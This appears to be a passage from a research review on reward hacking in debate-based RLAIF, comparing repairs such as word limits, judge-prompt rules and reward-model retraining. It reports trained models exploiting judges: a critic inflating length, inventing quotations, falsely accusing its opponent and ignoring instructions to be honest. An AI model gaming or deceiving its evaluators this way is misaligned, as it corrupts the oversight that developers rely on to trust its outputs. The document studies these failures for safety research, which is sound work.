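Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that shares the paper's title. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may have stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limits, he used bold type and emphatic language. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and when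 Alice could reply, she wrote in capitals and made accusations.

Instructions to be honest did not prevent this behaviour. In most runs Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training he rarely did so. Training also overrode a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers, and her peak accuracy was similar to that in runs with the normal prompt.

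Better critiques alone would not necessarily solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying a fixed set of solutions correctly, and the model learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Bob could recognize errors but had trouble convincing a weaker judge that they were errors.

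### Repairs tested in training

Developers usually repair a reward after finding an exploit. A repair can work on saved outputs and still fail in training, so the table includes only repairs that researchers tested by training a policy.

| Repair | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| A rule against manipulation in the judge's prompt | Liu and colleagues: the policy still learned to deceive the judge that had this rule |
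| New penalties for the judge to apply every five steps | Baldo and colleagues: a higher peak and a smaller decline |
| Automatic rejection of the winning pattern | Lyu and colleagues: another pattern spread 10 or 20 steps later |
| A word limit on critiques | Kenton and colleagues: the critic stopped dominating |
| A required step-by-step format | Kenton and colleagues: a lower peak and a faster decline |
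| Choosing between two solutions instead of grading one | Kenton and colleagues: faster exploitation |
| One retraining of the reward model on exploiting outputs | Baldo and colleagues: a similar rise and fall, mostly with new exploits |
| Repeated retraining on new outputs | Wolf and colleagues: less overoptimization in later rounds, though some policies did not recover |

Editing the prompt is the easiest repair, but it has the weakest evidence from training. Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated one judge's errors on mathematics by removing the question from the prompt, but their tests used fixed answers. Liu and colleagues tested a rule only indirectly, because the judge with the rule supplied the labels and gold scores but not the reward during training. A rule that names known tricks probably helps only until the policy finds one that the rule doesn't cover. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest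 adding rules to the judge's prompt to restrain Bob, but only as a possibility for future research.

A program that enforces a rule outside the judge can't be persuaded to ignore it. The rule's success seems to depend on how much it rules out. Blocking a single string leaves every other string available, whereas a word limit removed excessive length from all of Bob's critiques. The required format for Alice's solutions was also broad, but Kenton and colleagues speculate that it diverted effort from the mathematics.

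Judges can fail at paired comparisons, which complicates the case for rewards based on rankings. Wang, Zhu and colleagues improved their policy with a reward based on counting wins, but they measured the improvement partly on benchmarks judged by a language model. Kenton and colleagues checked the judge against an answer key and found that it often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Comparing answers may make better use of a judge's preferences without making those preferences more accurate.

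Retraining works best when the new labels target the weakness. The reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on rejected openings resisted empty answers almost completely, but no one has reported training a policy against it for long enough to show whether other weaknesses remain. Training for ordinary accuracy can make a verifier easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited a fine-tuned verifier more often than the model it was fine-tuned from. The evidence for repeated retraining is stronger than for a single update, but each round needs reliable labels for the newest exploits, and a judge fooled by those exploits can't provide them.

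### Whether any fixed reward can hold

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. Their evidence is that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. The hypothesis applies equally to a frozen distilled reward model, so it gives no reason to prefer either kind of reward.

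The runs in which xVerify-3B and gpt-oss-120b held up seem to contradict the hypothesis, but they may have been too short to reveal an exploit like the one Liu and colleagues found. The hypothesis is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always attribute the absence of an exploit to too little training.

An answer key is also a fixed reward, and the policy trained with it reached the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. An answer key has far fewer errors to exploit when the only goal is a correct final answer. It can still reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, which their accuracy measure would not detect. The hypothesis is therefore most worrying for tasks such as essays and advice, which have no answer key and for which every available reward has errors a policy could learn to exploit.

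The hypothesis still partly applies to debate, because the judge in debate is also frozen. Bob improves as the policy does, so the judge receives new objections to new exploits even though its weights don't change. But the judge still decides whether those objections are valid, and Bob's invented quotations show that it can reward false ones.
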